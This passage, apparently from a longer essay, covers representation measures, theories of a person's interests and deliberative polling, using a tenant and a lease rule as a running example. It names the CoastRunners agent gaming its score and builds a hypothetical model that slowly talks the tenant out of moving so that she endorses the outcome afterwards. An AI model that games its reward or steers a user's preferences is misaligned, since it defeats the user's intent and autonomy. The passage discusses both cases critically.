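Counting agreements bill by bill has a gap of its own, because it gives every bill the same weight for every voter. Ahler and Broockman set this matter aside in their main analysis, as does the research they criticise. A simple way to include it is

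weighted agreement = Σ w · a / Σ w

where a is 1 if the legislator and the voter agree on a bill and 0 if they don't, w is how much the voter cares about that bill, and the sums run over all 25 comparisons. Suppose Voters 2 and 4 care twice as much about the stimulus as about anything else, and every other weight is 1. The weights now add up to 27. Schiff still has 18 points, which gives him 0.67, while the moderate has 19 and gets 0.70. She becomes the better representative without anyone changing position.

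Opinion benchmarks can also ignore how much each question matters to a person. OpinionQA weights its 1,498 questions equally, so a model that got only the lease rule wrong would lose less than a thousandth of its score, even if that rule mattered most to the tenant. Researchers could ask people how important each issue is to them, but one person's "very important" may not equal another's. Importance ratings can also predict behaviour poorly, as they did when people rated how much abstract qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then scored actual responses.

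### Following opinion and matching it

Political scientists disagree about another measurement as well. *Congruence* is whether a legislator votes the way most constituents want. *Responsiveness* is how much more likely legislators are to vote yes when more of their constituents are in favour. It is the slope β in

Y = α + β · S

where Y is 1 for a yes vote and 0 for a no, S is the share of constituents in favour, and α is a constant.

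Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, uses an example to show why congruence and responsiveness can diverge. Suppose the minimum wage is $11 and citizens want $10, but then change their minds and want $11. A perfectly responsive government raises the wage by a dollar to $12, which is too high. A government that ignores the change keeps the wage at $11, which is what people now want.

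To see how often this happens, Matsusaka collected 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws in ten US states. Opponents later forced a referendum on each law, so the legislators and their constituents voted on the same text. Legislators sided with the majority in their districts 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses. But when Matsusaka calculated both measures for each law in each chamber, responsiveness accounted for only 0.6 per cent of the variation in congruence.

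The two measures even gave opposite results when comparing laws that voters kept with laws they repealed. On the laws voters kept, 79.6 per cent of legislators' votes matched the majority in their districts, compared with 48.8 per cent on the repealed laws. Responsiveness was higher on the repealed laws (3.20, against 2.69), so anyone relying on it would conclude that legislators represented people better on the laws that voters rejected.

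Testing a model by asking it to answer as different groups can mislead in the same way. In this invented example, two models estimate support for the lease rule.

| Group | Actual support | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home owners | 25% | 55% | 45% |
| Students | 45% | 75% | 45% |
| Other tenants | 65% | 95% | 45% |

Model A's estimates change by exactly the right amount from group to group, so its responsiveness is 1, but they are all 30 points too high. It identifies the majority view correctly for only one group, the other tenants. Model B gives the same figure for every group, so its responsiveness is zero, but its average error is about 13 points and it identifies the majority view correctly for two of the three groups. A researcher who reported only that Model A adapts to the group it is told to represent would be correct, but would be recommending the less accurate model.

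The choice of measure can also change conclusions about whom a government serves. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that American policy responded more to the rich than to the poor. According to Matsusaka, later researchers who measured congruence instead found little difference between the two groups, or the reverse.

Matsusaka prefers congruence, but he starts by defining good representation as voting the way constituents would, which is the delegate's standard. A trustee who scored badly by that standard could reply that the majority was wrong.

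Matsusaka's data avoid one weakness of polls, which usually ask about a law only in general terms. In the referendums, people voted on the exact law, with real consequences and after a campaign. He therefore suggests that, if the campaigns changed people's minds, his figures show how well legislators matched their constituents' informed preferences. During a campaign over the lease rule, an opponent might well have pointed out how it would affect people who planned to move. A representative who had matched the tenant's survey answer could then find that the tenant voted the other way.

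## What is an interest, and who may say what it is?

Pitkin argued that a representative who goes against people's wishes needs a reason based on their interest, but she never explained how to find out what that interest is. Philosophers have mostly approached the problem by asking what makes a life go well for the person living it. They disagree about how much this depends on what the person wants, and therefore about how far anyone else could know better than that person what is good for them.

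### Wants, corrected wants and goods

The simplest account is that people's interests lie in getting what they prefer. Even on this account, one survey answer isn't enough to measure someone's interests, because people have other preferences too. A tenant might answer that the city should allow only twelve-month leases, but also want to move in six months. A model that served her preferences would have to count both.

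More seriously, people can get what they want and be worse off. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. People can also benefit from things they don't want. Someone who has never tried pineapple may have no desire for it, even though she would love it.

Cases like these have led many philosophers to replace actual preferences with informed ones. According to a forum post co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88, the economist John Harsanyi counted the preferences a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt described a psychological test in which a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant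 facts. The tenant might stop supporting the lease rule if she vividly pictured herself paying rent on an empty flat.

She might still support the rule once informed, though, if she does so for her neighbours' sake. Getting her way would then fulfil an informed preference without making her own life better. Sobel notes that these accounts usually exclude some informed desires from a person's own good, which allows for deliberate self-sacrifice, but that nobody has found an easy way to say which desires to exclude.

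Informed people also have different needs from uninformed ones. The post co-written by crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up the times. A fully informed version of her would not want to look them up, because she would already know them. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by asking what the informed version would want the actual person to want. In the tenant's case, the informed version already knows whether the landlord would agree to an early exit, and she would want the actual tenant to ask him.

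Other philosophers hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Gabriel lists physical health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth, and reports that most people accept some core list like this, even if they disagree about the details. The table shows what would count as serving the tenant under each account.

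| What an interest is | What would serve the tenant |
|---|---|
| Satisfied preferences | As much as possible of both things she wants, the protection and the move |
| Informed preferences | The result she would want if she knew how the rule affects her move and what each outcome would be like |
| What an informed version of her would want for her | The steps that version would want her to take now, such as asking about an early exit |
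| Goods that don't depend on preference | A secure home, and enough control over her life to leave it |

Even the last account doesn't simply allow a model to overrule her, since autonomy is on the list. The list also doesn't rank its goods, so it can't be used to determine whether a secure home or the freedom to take a job elsewhere matters more to this tenant.

### Why correct preferences at all?

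David Enoch argued in 2005 that anyone who believes preferences make things good has no justification for correcting them. He compares correcting preferences to changing the battery in a watch, which makes sense because there is a right time, whatever the watch shows. If the watch's reading *determined* the time, any reading would be correct and nobody would need to improve it. Enoch suspects that philosophers who insist on informed preferences are adjusting the procedure for correcting them until it produces answers they already think are right.

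Sobel replies with the example of a test to find out which ice cream someone likes best. The organisers might have her clean her palate between flavours and change the order in which she tastes them. They want her to respond to what each ice cream is like, without the aftertaste of toothpaste, and aren't steering her towards a correct flavour. Information about a marriage or a lease likewise helps someone respond to what it is like. Enoch was not convinced, and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

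The dispute affects what a representative may claim to know. *On the limits of idealized values* defines the view under attack as the claim that something is valuable for a person "if and only if, and because" she would value it after such a correction. Enoch objects to the word "because". Without it, informed preferences are only evidence of what is good for someone, and a model with better evidence could reasonably set them aside. Fumagalli's *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* discusses an evidential account of this kind separately from the theory it defends. If the "because" is kept, a model can still be wrong about what the tenant would want if informed, but it can't appeal to a good of hers that is unrelated to what she would want.

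### Could anyone know enough to compare whole lives?

Sobel defends the reason for correcting preferences, but he had argued earlier, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that basing well-being on full information is unworkable. One problem is that people change. The fully informed versions of the tenant at 30 and at 60 might give conflicting advice. Choosing one version seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires some way of weighing one against the other.

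Knowing what a life is like may also require living it, and living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. Someone who has spent decades as a nun can't then find out what those decades would have been like for a person who had never had faith. Sobel's best remedy is for the informed version of the person to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from outside may be very different from living it, and recovering so many lives might drive her mad. She might also compare an ordinary life with the perfection she has known and decide that the actual person would be better off dead, much as we might despair of our own lives after severe brain damage.

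Connie Rosati raised a related doubt in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. Choosing peach ice cream over licorice doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of stubborn insensitivity means choosing which feelings to develop and which to stifle. Normally, only a particular sort of person can fully appreciate each life. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows how puzzling such an adviser would be, but not that she is impossible.

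The post co-written by crazy88 proposes replacing the single adviser with a parliament. A computer would simulate many versions of the person, starting at different ages and developing differently, and some of them would form a parliament that votes and trades favours. No member has to live several lives, so none needs amnesia, and the voting combines their conflicting voices. The post concedes that members might still look down on ordinary lives, that none of them could compare every life, and that careless selection might produce a parliament of the insane. It defends the parliament only as a way for an AI system to estimate what is good for someone, not as a definition of it, since an estimate needs only to be reasonably accurate and a definition would have to be right in every case.

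Norlin suggests a more modest account, based on what a person would want if she knew everything *she* is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. This would avoid most of the difficulties, because nobody would have to experience every possible life.

These objections apply most strongly to choices that would change the person who makes them. A tenant who learns that a lease rule conflicts with her planned move is still the same person, so it is fairly clear how she would vote on the rule if she knew. Whether she should move is a harder question, because in a new city she might come to care about different people and different work. Even if a model is right about the lease rule, it may not be able to judge whether she should move.

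### Would she have to take the advice?

Rosati also doubts that the actual person would have any reason to listen to an ideal adviser, even if one existed. To understand how much a blunt woman hurts her friends by pointing out their faults, the adviser would have to feel for those friends. If the woman lacks that empathy, she may not care what the adviser wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself wants him to order a chocolate pie. According to Rosati, what is good for people has to connect with what they care about.

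Norlin leaves open whether real people would care what their adviser wanted, since that is an empirical question. He also notes that Rosati's own test uses "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. So she might accept an account based on what people would want in those conditions.

Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify people with their current motives, even though people may have ideals of character that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu answers in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that such ideals are among a person's motives. If the tenant is timid but wants to be bolder, that wish helps determine what her informed self would advise, so the advice is less likely to seem like a stranger's.

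The replies seem to justify modest corrections. The tenant has some reason to accept advice that starts from facts she could check and things she already cares about. That reason gets weaker the more the adviser's conclusion depends on feelings she doesn't have, even if the adviser knows far more than she does.

### Who may act on a claim about interests?

People can learn to want what suits somebody else, which gives political theorists a more practical reason to argue about interests. Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that the powerful sometimes get their way by shaping what others want, so that no grievance arises. One of his examples came from Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed controls on air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Crenson concluded that the company's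 reputation for power had helped keep the issue off the agenda without the company having to campaign. A poll in Gary might have found little demand for cleaner air. Lukes thought it reasonable to assume that people would rather not be poisoned, even if they never say so, provided that cleaner air doesn't put them out of work.

William Connolly proposed a general test in *The Terms of Political Discourse* (1974). One policy is more in a person's real interest than another if she would choose its results for herself after experiencing the results of both. Taken literally, the test runs into Sobel's problem, because the residents of Gary couldn't live through the same years both with and without the smoke, though they could compare their city with East Chicago.

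Claims about real interests are also useful to anyone who wants to dominate other people. A party or a company can dismiss what people say by claiming that their real interests lie elsewhere, then treat their protests as a sign of confusion. Because of this danger, Lukes denied that the powerful may decide what is in the interests of the people they have power over. He thought those people should decide for themselves, with some independence from that power, for example by taking part in democratic politics. Connolly's test also relies on the person's own choice, but it is the choice she would make if she had more experience.

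Denying that people's interests can differ from their opinions is just as risky. Suppose a landlords' association uses false figures to persuade tenants that short notice periods keep rents down. If tenants' interests are whatever they now say they want, the campaign has changed their interests, and a representative who votes for shorter notice serves those interests. Nobody could then object that the campaign harmed the tenants by changing their minds.

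We can keep the distinction and still limit what people may do with it. A doctor may know that a patient is harming himself by refusing an operation and still have no right to operate. Similarly, a model may have good evidence that a vote would be bad for the tenant but no authority to overrule her. The evidence gives it a reason to speak to her before she decides.

A group may have no settled will for a model to discover. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that polls, deliberative polls and AI summaries all produce reasonable representations of a collective will, but that this will has no form independent of the procedure used to find it. They recommend using the results as a compass to help a group think about where it might go, and warn against treating them as binding decisions. Two careful procedures could give different accounts of what a city's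 tenants want, and a company could pick the one it preferred and call it the tenants' will.

### From theories of interest to targets for AI

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, brought informed preferences into the debate about AI. He asked what designers should make a hypothetical AI do if it were far more capable than people. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box B Fred's *volition*, meaning what he would want if he knew the facts. For humanity as a whole, he proposed that the AI follow "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had also grown up further together and become more the people we wished we were. The AI would act only where the resulting wishes agree.

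Agreement here isn't a majority vote. A weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of people could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also describes three ways in which an estimate of someone's volition can go wrong:

- *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't.
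- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the estimate to the person as he is now. It is short if he would readily agree, medium if he would need a long education first, and long if he would find it incomprehensible.

The tenant would probably agree immediately that the lease rule conflicts with her move, so this is a short-distance estimate. Convincing her that she wants the job mainly to please her family would take much longer, so that estimate is more distant. Yudkowsky would allow distant estimates more readily to prevent disasters than to bring about particular goods. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't grasp now, that may be a reason not to destroy all the cheesecake, but not to fill our lives with it.

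Yudkowsky also recognised the danger of domination. People extrapolate each other's wishes badly and are too quick to interfere in other people's lives for their own good, so a friend should go no further than Fred would agree to. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", the friend should accept that, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky exempts his hypothetical AI from this rule because he thinks that obeying a dangerous wish after a warning could amount to murder. A language model acting for a tenant seems closer to the friend, since its estimates can easily be wrong and she can still reply. But the rule protects her only from being overruled, so it doesn't help if the model has talked her into agreeing.

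Gabriel lists possible targets for AI, from instructions to moral values, and each later target can be read as fixing problems with the one before. Following instructions literally can defeat their purpose. In the computer game CoastRunners, an AI agent trained to maximise its score drove its boat in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Following intentions avoids this, but people can intend foolish or harmful things. A system that infers preferences from behaviour can act when nobody has instructed it, but many different sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour, and emergencies are too rare to reveal what people would want in one. Aligning AI with informed preferences removes some mistakes, and aligning it with interests protects people from harming themselves.

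Gabriel thinks interests can't settle what people owe each other. Stealing may be in someone's interest and still be wrong. If the lease rule would cost the tenant money but save many others from eviction, her interest alone doesn't determine how the city should vote. He therefore favours moral principles that combine people's instructions with limits based on interests and rights. Since people disagree about morality, he thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing those principles.

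*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions whether AI should be aligned with preferences even when it serves only one person. A preference only ranks one option above another, so a system that doesn't know the reasons behind it can't tell how it extends to a new case. The tenant may have said yes because she fears eviction or because she cares about her neighbours, and these reasons would lead to different answers about a proposal to protect only new tenants. People also face choices in which they can't weigh their values against each other. Someone choosing between staying poor in a democracy and moving to a rich country without political freedom may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. Standard models of preference can't represent this because they give every outcome a number.

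Preferences can also change in ways that more information doesn't explain, such as when someone takes up a new way of life. Her later preferences are then no more rational than her earlier ones, so appealing to informed preferences doesn't show which ones an assistant should serve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* instead proposes aligning assistants with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit when it is unsure what the person wants, leave hard choices to her, respect the values behind her requests, let those values develop without manipulating her, and consider other people. The people affected would have to agree on the detailed standards.

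This fits the model that tells the tenant about the conflict and then asks her what to do. But it leaves a difficult term undefined because, by the paper's own account, there is no obvious way to distinguish legitimate changes in a person's values from manipulation.

### Judging events by how the person feels at the end

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to express such limits mathematically. They point out that a test based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets their approval by changing what they want. Their model therefore tracks a person's preferences and beliefs along with the state of the world, and the AI's actions can change all three. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within several constraints.

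The constraint they call reflective endorsement judges a whole course of events, τ, by the preferences the person has at the end, θ_T:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here D is how dissatisfied she is, looking back, compared with other courses of action that were readily available, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. The idea is sensible, because people often regret getting what they wanted at the time or are grateful for something they resisted. But it makes the final judgment depend on preferences that the AI may have helped create.

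Suppose a model signs the tenant up for a year and then spends six months talking her out of moving. It praises the neighbourhood, mentions her friends and changes the subject when the new job comes up. By the end she is happy to have stayed, so D is zero and the model passes. Another model helps her leave as she planned. If the new job is dull and she wishes she had stayed, D is high and this model may fail. Training an AI to meet this constraint alone would give it an incentive to use the first method.

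Her earlier wishes don't provide an easy correction. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how she feels about it while leading it, not on how she would have felt about it had she led a different one. If so, even if she would have disliked staying had she left, that doesn't show staying was bad for her. The complaint against the first model then has to be about how it changed her mind.

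Kanwal and Tran's constraint on influence compares the person's expected preferences with those she would have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention, and adds up the gap over time. The invented figures below show how much the tenant wants to move, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the last row, a different model truthfully tells her in the first month that the employer has cancelled the job.

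| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Model that talks her out of moving | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 21 |
| Model that tells her the news | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 36 |

A limit of 20 on the total would stop the manipulation, but it would also stop the honest model, which has the larger total because its news took effect at once. Any limit that allows the honest model also allows the manipulative one. Kanwal and Tran add a second limit, intended to control how fast preferences change. As written, it caps the size of the gap at any moment, which is 6 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the two models either.

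A different baseline would distinguish the honest model from the manipulative one. Compared with a good human adviser, who would have told her the news but not talked her out of a real job, the honest model has a gap of zero and the manipulative one still has a gap of 21. Kanwal and Tran allow for this, and suggest a human tutor as the baseline in education. But whoever chooses the adviser has already decided which kinds of influence are acceptable, which is what the constraint was meant to help determine.

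Their other constraints cover part of the problem:

- *Epistemic integrity* forbids the AI to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This rules out lying to the tenant about the job. It applies only to facts, so praise for the neighbourhood that is accurate and endlessly repeated could pass.
- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. Talking the tenant out of moving could improve this score, since she no longer feels torn between a secure home and a new job.
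- *Empowerment* asks the AI to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. This is the best argument against signing a year's lease for her. But Kanwal and Tran describe it only in words, and an AI that has made her wishes more predictable has also reduced the uncertainty that calls for caution.

Together these constraints would catch crude manipulation, and they require developers to state assumptions that a match score hides. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they have not set the limits, the baseline or the measures of dissatisfaction and error. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

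Kanwal and Tran also discuss a stricter rule, which they attribute to Carroll and colleagues. It accepts only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to all of a person's earlier and later preferences, so it avoids choosing between them. Kanwal and Tran object that it would often recommend doing nothing. In the tenant's case, the rule could stop a model from talking her out of moving, but it could also stop it from helping her move, because some later version of her might wish she had stayed.

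## How far do opinions change when people deliberate?

A fully informed person is hypothetical, but researchers can give real people some balanced information and a few days to think, then ask them the same questions again. The best-studied way to do this is the deliberative poll, which the American political scientist James Fishkin developed. If people's answers hardly change, a model that matches an ordinary survey also comes close to their considered opinions, but if the answers change a lot, even a model that matches the survey perfectly may reflect views that people would give up after a weekend of discussion.

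### How a deliberative poll works

1. Researchers draw a random sample of the public and survey it before giving anyone information about the topic.
2. They invite people from the sample to an event lasting a few days, pay their costs and send them a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal. Advisers with opposing views check the briefing for balance.
3. At the event, the researchers assign participants at random to small groups. Trained moderators take each group through the competing arguments without giving their own opinions.
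4. Each group agrees on questions to put to panels of experts or politicians who disagree with one another.
5. At the end, participants privately fill in the same questionnaire as before.
6. Where possible, a control group that didn't attend also answers both surveys, which shows how much opinions would have changed anyway.

Voters have little reason to study an issue when each of them has one opinion among millions. Fishkin expects a group of a dozen to motivate people to weigh the arguments, because each person matters more. The group does not vote or try to reach a consensus, so participants can disagree with it without anyone knowing.

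Fishkin and his colleagues say that the second survey shows what the public *would* think if it had more information and thought harder. Its answers are the participants' considered opinions, but only an estimate of everyone else's, because most people haven't formed any. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the participants resemble the public. It also assumes that information and argument changed the participants' minds, rather than something else about the weekend.

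### Manchester, 1994

*Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, describes the first deliberative poll. Interviewers questioned 869 people in Britain about crime, and 301 of them came to Manchester for a weekend in April 1994. To encourage attendance, the organisers offered £50, a good hotel and a tour of a television studio. Those who came resembled those who stayed at home in most respects, though they knew somewhat more about law and politics. They spent five and a half hours in small groups, three questioning experts and two questioning members of Parliament.

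The participants learned a good deal about the topic. On four questions about the legal system, the average share of correct answers rose from 53.3 to 71.4 per cent. The share who knew that Britain had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community put together rose from 20 per cent before the event to 58 per cent afterwards. The participants' general political knowledge did not improve.

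The average answer changed significantly on 35 of 52 questions. On a five-point scale, agreement with sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, while support for a suspect's right to stay silent under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19. But participants supported the death penalty about as strongly after the weekend (3.79) as before it (3.80).

Although that average held steady, only 58 per cent of participants gave exactly the same answer about the death penalty both times. On a typical question, more than half changed their answer and between 10 and 15 per cent switched sides. A model that had predicted every participant's first answer would therefore have been wrong about many of their second answers, even where the group's average had not moved. Some of this change was probably the ordinary instability that Converse found in people who hadn't deliberated, but Manchester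 had no control group, so we can't tell how much.

Luskin and colleagues looked for signs that learning was behind the changes. In four of five policy areas, people who answered all seven factual questions correctly at the end had moved modestly further in the group's general direction than people who got none right, by 7 to 10 per cent of the scale. Two days of discussion can't make up for a lifetime of inattention, so Luskin and colleagues claim only that participants came out looking more like ideal citizens than before. They suggest that the direction opinions moved may be more informative than where those opinions ended up.

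### America in One Room, 2019

A later poll had a control group and covered harder subjects. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas in September 2019. All but three completed the event, and 844 other voters served as controls. Participants rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

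The researchers classified 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15 per cent of Democrats and 15 per cent of Republicans chose opposite ends of the scale, and most members of each party who took a side took the same side as their party's extremes. After the weekend, the two parties' averages were closer together on 22 of the 26. On 20 proposals, the change was significant when compared with the control group, whose answers hardly moved. (That count includes one proposal on which both parties ended up in favour.)

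The table gives the average ratings for six of the proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government savings bond for every newborn | 6.82 | 3.51 | 2.68 | 1.35 |
| Federal minimum wage of $15 an hour | 8.31 | 6.34 | 3.26 | 2.57 |
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 | 2.39 | 7.05 | 4.72 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 | 8.56 | 4.24 | 6.15 |
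| Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.94 | 3.5 | 2.96 |
| Repeal the estate tax | 3.33 | 3.27 | 5.66 | 5.42 |

The "baby bond" would grow until the child turned 18 and then help to pay for education or another start in life. A model that had matched the Democrats' first answers exactly would have had an average of 6.82, 3.31 points above their average after the weekend. Against the second survey, its score under OpinionQA's formula would be at most 1 − 3.31/10, or about 0.67, because the Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference between two averages. The model would also have put support among Democrats at 62 per cent when only 21 per cent still supported the bonds. A model that had matched the Republicans' first answers, with an average of 2.68, would have been closer to the Democrats' new average.

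This was the largest shift in any party's average. Across all 26 proposals, ignoring direction, the Democratic average moved by about 0.7 points and the Republican average by about 1.1. A model that matched the first survey would have been roughly right about both parties on many proposals, such as the estate tax, and badly wrong on a few, but its developers could not have identified those few from the first survey.

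On baby bonds, the parties moved closer together even though both became more opposed, because Democrats moved further. On the Green New Deal, the gap widened slightly, though by no more than chance could explain. People who had started at 0 or 10 moved towards the other side on all 26 proposals. Some of that was unavoidable, since anyone at either end who changed their answer could only move inward, but the participants moved significantly more than the controls.

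Participants also became warmer towards the other party. To measure this, the researchers used a "feeling thermometer", on which higher ratings mean warmer feelings. The effect of the event is the participants' change minus the controls' change:

effect = (P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

where P and C are the average ratings given by participants and controls, and 1 and 2 refer to the two surveys. Democrats who took part rated Republicans at 19.49 before and 32.56 after, while the ratings of Democrats in the control group went from 21.75 to 21.06. The effect is therefore 13.07 + 0.69, or 13.76 points. For Republicans' feelings about Democrats it was 14.89 points. The feelings were still cool, but Fishkin and colleagues regard these as large effects compared with those of other experiments that tried to reduce hostility between parties.

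### What was left a year later

For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups again during the 2020 presidential campaign. They combined each person's answers on the polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Participants' average score | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
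| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Most of the change had disappeared by July 2020. Small differences from the original answers remained, but they vanished when the researchers accounted for how the controls had changed. The warmer feelings towards the other party had faded as well.

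Other effects lasted. Participants were following the campaign more closely than controls and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They had also become more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress, although the event had not covered this and their scores had not risen immediately afterward. Fishkin and colleagues call this combination a civic awakening.

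They also report a difference in voting intentions. In October 2020, 59.5 per cent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 per cent for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points. Among controls, the gap was 4 points. The weekend did not cause all of this difference, because the participants had been more liberal and better educated than the controls from the start. When the researchers predicted participants' votes from their original characteristics, the predictions were accurate for most people but underestimated support for Biden among those with scores between 3 and 5. Their analysis attributes an increase of about two percentage points in the chance of voting for Biden to changes in policy views over the weekend, which leaves most of the gap to other causes.

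Fishkin and colleagues don't see the fading of policy opinions after deliberation as a failure. They argue that a government consulting the public wants its judgement while the arguments are fresh, and that afterwards people forget, go back to their usual news sources and hear one-sided campaigns. This is a good answer for a government that is about to decide, but it is less helpful for a model that represents someone for years. If the model keeps acting on what she thought after deliberating, it ignores what she says now, which may be an opinion she holds only because she has forgotten the case against it. The model would have to remind her of that case and ask her again.

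### Was it the discussion that changed their minds?

Much of this evidence comes from the method's developers. Luskin and colleagues disclose that "Deliberative Polling" is a registered trademark and that the research centre Fishkin directed received trademark fees that funded research. It is therefore useful that Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, tried to explain the changes in opinion and could not.

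The EuroPolis experiment brought 348 people from across the European Union to Brussels for three days in 2009 to discuss immigration and climate change. Another 729 people served as controls. Both groups answered surveys in April and August, and the participants also answered surveys when they arrived and when they left. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants' support for fighting climate change even at the economy's expense was 5.87 in April, 6.65 when they left and 6.32 in August. The controls' support rose from 5.56 to 5.80, so some of the increase might have happened without the event. After adjusting for people's starting positions and backgrounds, Sanders estimates that the event raised support by 0.37 points. Participants also became more favourable to immigration.

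The arguments people heard in their groups may not explain all of their change in opinion. More than half of the participants' shift on climate change happened before they arrived, when their average was 6.29. They may have read the briefing or followed the news more closely, or the whole public may have shifted (nobody surveyed the controls at that point). Participants also came to think better of the European Union itself, which was not one of the two topics. Sanders suggests that simply meeting other Europeans in a friendly atmosphere might have this effect.

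Sanders then tested five possible explanations:

- *Self-selection.* People who give up a weekend to discuss politics may change their minds more easily than others. Sanders couldn't test this directly, but adjusting the data to make participants resemble the controls made no difference.
- *Knowledge.* People who learned more should have changed more, but they did not do so to any significant degree.
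- *Quality of discussion.* Groups whose members rated their discussion highly did not change more than other groups.
- *Conformity.* People whose views differed from their group's average should have moved towards it. Those who had rated immigration as more important than their group did so, but there was no general pattern.
- *Persuasive arguments.* Participants rated how much the briefing, the experts, the politicians and informal conversations had helped to clarify their thinking. These ratings rarely predicted any change.

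Sanders counted 72 possible effects in the tests of the last four explanations, although the tables list 64. Either way, chance alone would produce three or four significant results. There were four, one of them in the wrong direction. He concluded that the effect of deliberation was real but that none of the explanations was satisfactory.

One reply is that the measures were crude. Sanders had independent ratings of discussion quality for only seven of the 25 groups, so he relied on what participants said about their own discussions. He also measured learning by how much a person's quiz score improved. Luskin and colleagues had warned against this in their Manchester analysis, because someone who starts with nearly full marks can't improve much, however much she learns. They used the final score instead and did find a link with opinion change, but a high final score may reflect what someone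 knew before she came.

In an experiment reported in 2010, Cynthia Farrar and colleagues ran a deliberative poll on two local topics in and around New Haven, Connecticut. People were already arguing about one, the expansion of an airport, but had paid little attention to the other, a plan for towns to share tax revenue. Half of the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed revenue sharing first. Between the two discussions, everyone answered the questions on both topics. By then they had all received the same briefing and made the same trip, but each half had discussed only one topic, so comparing the halves isolates the effect of the discussions. Opinions changed considerably on revenue sharing and only slightly on the airport.

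This suggests that organised discussion can change opinions by itself, mainly where people haven't already made up their minds. Fishkin and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that information alone does little. The early shift in EuroPolis is a reason to be careful about applying that conclusion to other topics.

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) examines what people said at a 2021 online event where 617 people from American colleges discussed political, climate and economic reforms. The researchers used language models to classify 6,232 statements by whether each one supported the proposal, included examples or anecdotes, and added anything new. Each additional point of average support expressed in a group, on a scale from 0 (all opposed) to 2 (all in favour), was associated with a rise of 1.60 points in its members' average rating of the proposal, out of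 10. For members who had said nothing about the proposal, the rise was 1.19 points. The link was stronger when speakers gave more examples and anecdotes, but new ideas made no detectable difference.

Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people respond to well-reasoned arguments. But their measure counts examples and anecdotes, and a moving story about one family can persuade people without being a good reason for a national policy. The event also had no control group, so the discussion may partly have reflected changes of mind that had already begun. The result also raises the possibility that chance affects someone's considered opinion. The tenant might come away with one view of the lease rule from a group with three people who had been evicted, and another from a group with three who had to break a lease to take a new job. This influence seemed small in Manchester, where moving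 a participant from the group least favourable to a policy to the most favourable one would have shifted her opinion by about 4 per cent of the scale on average.

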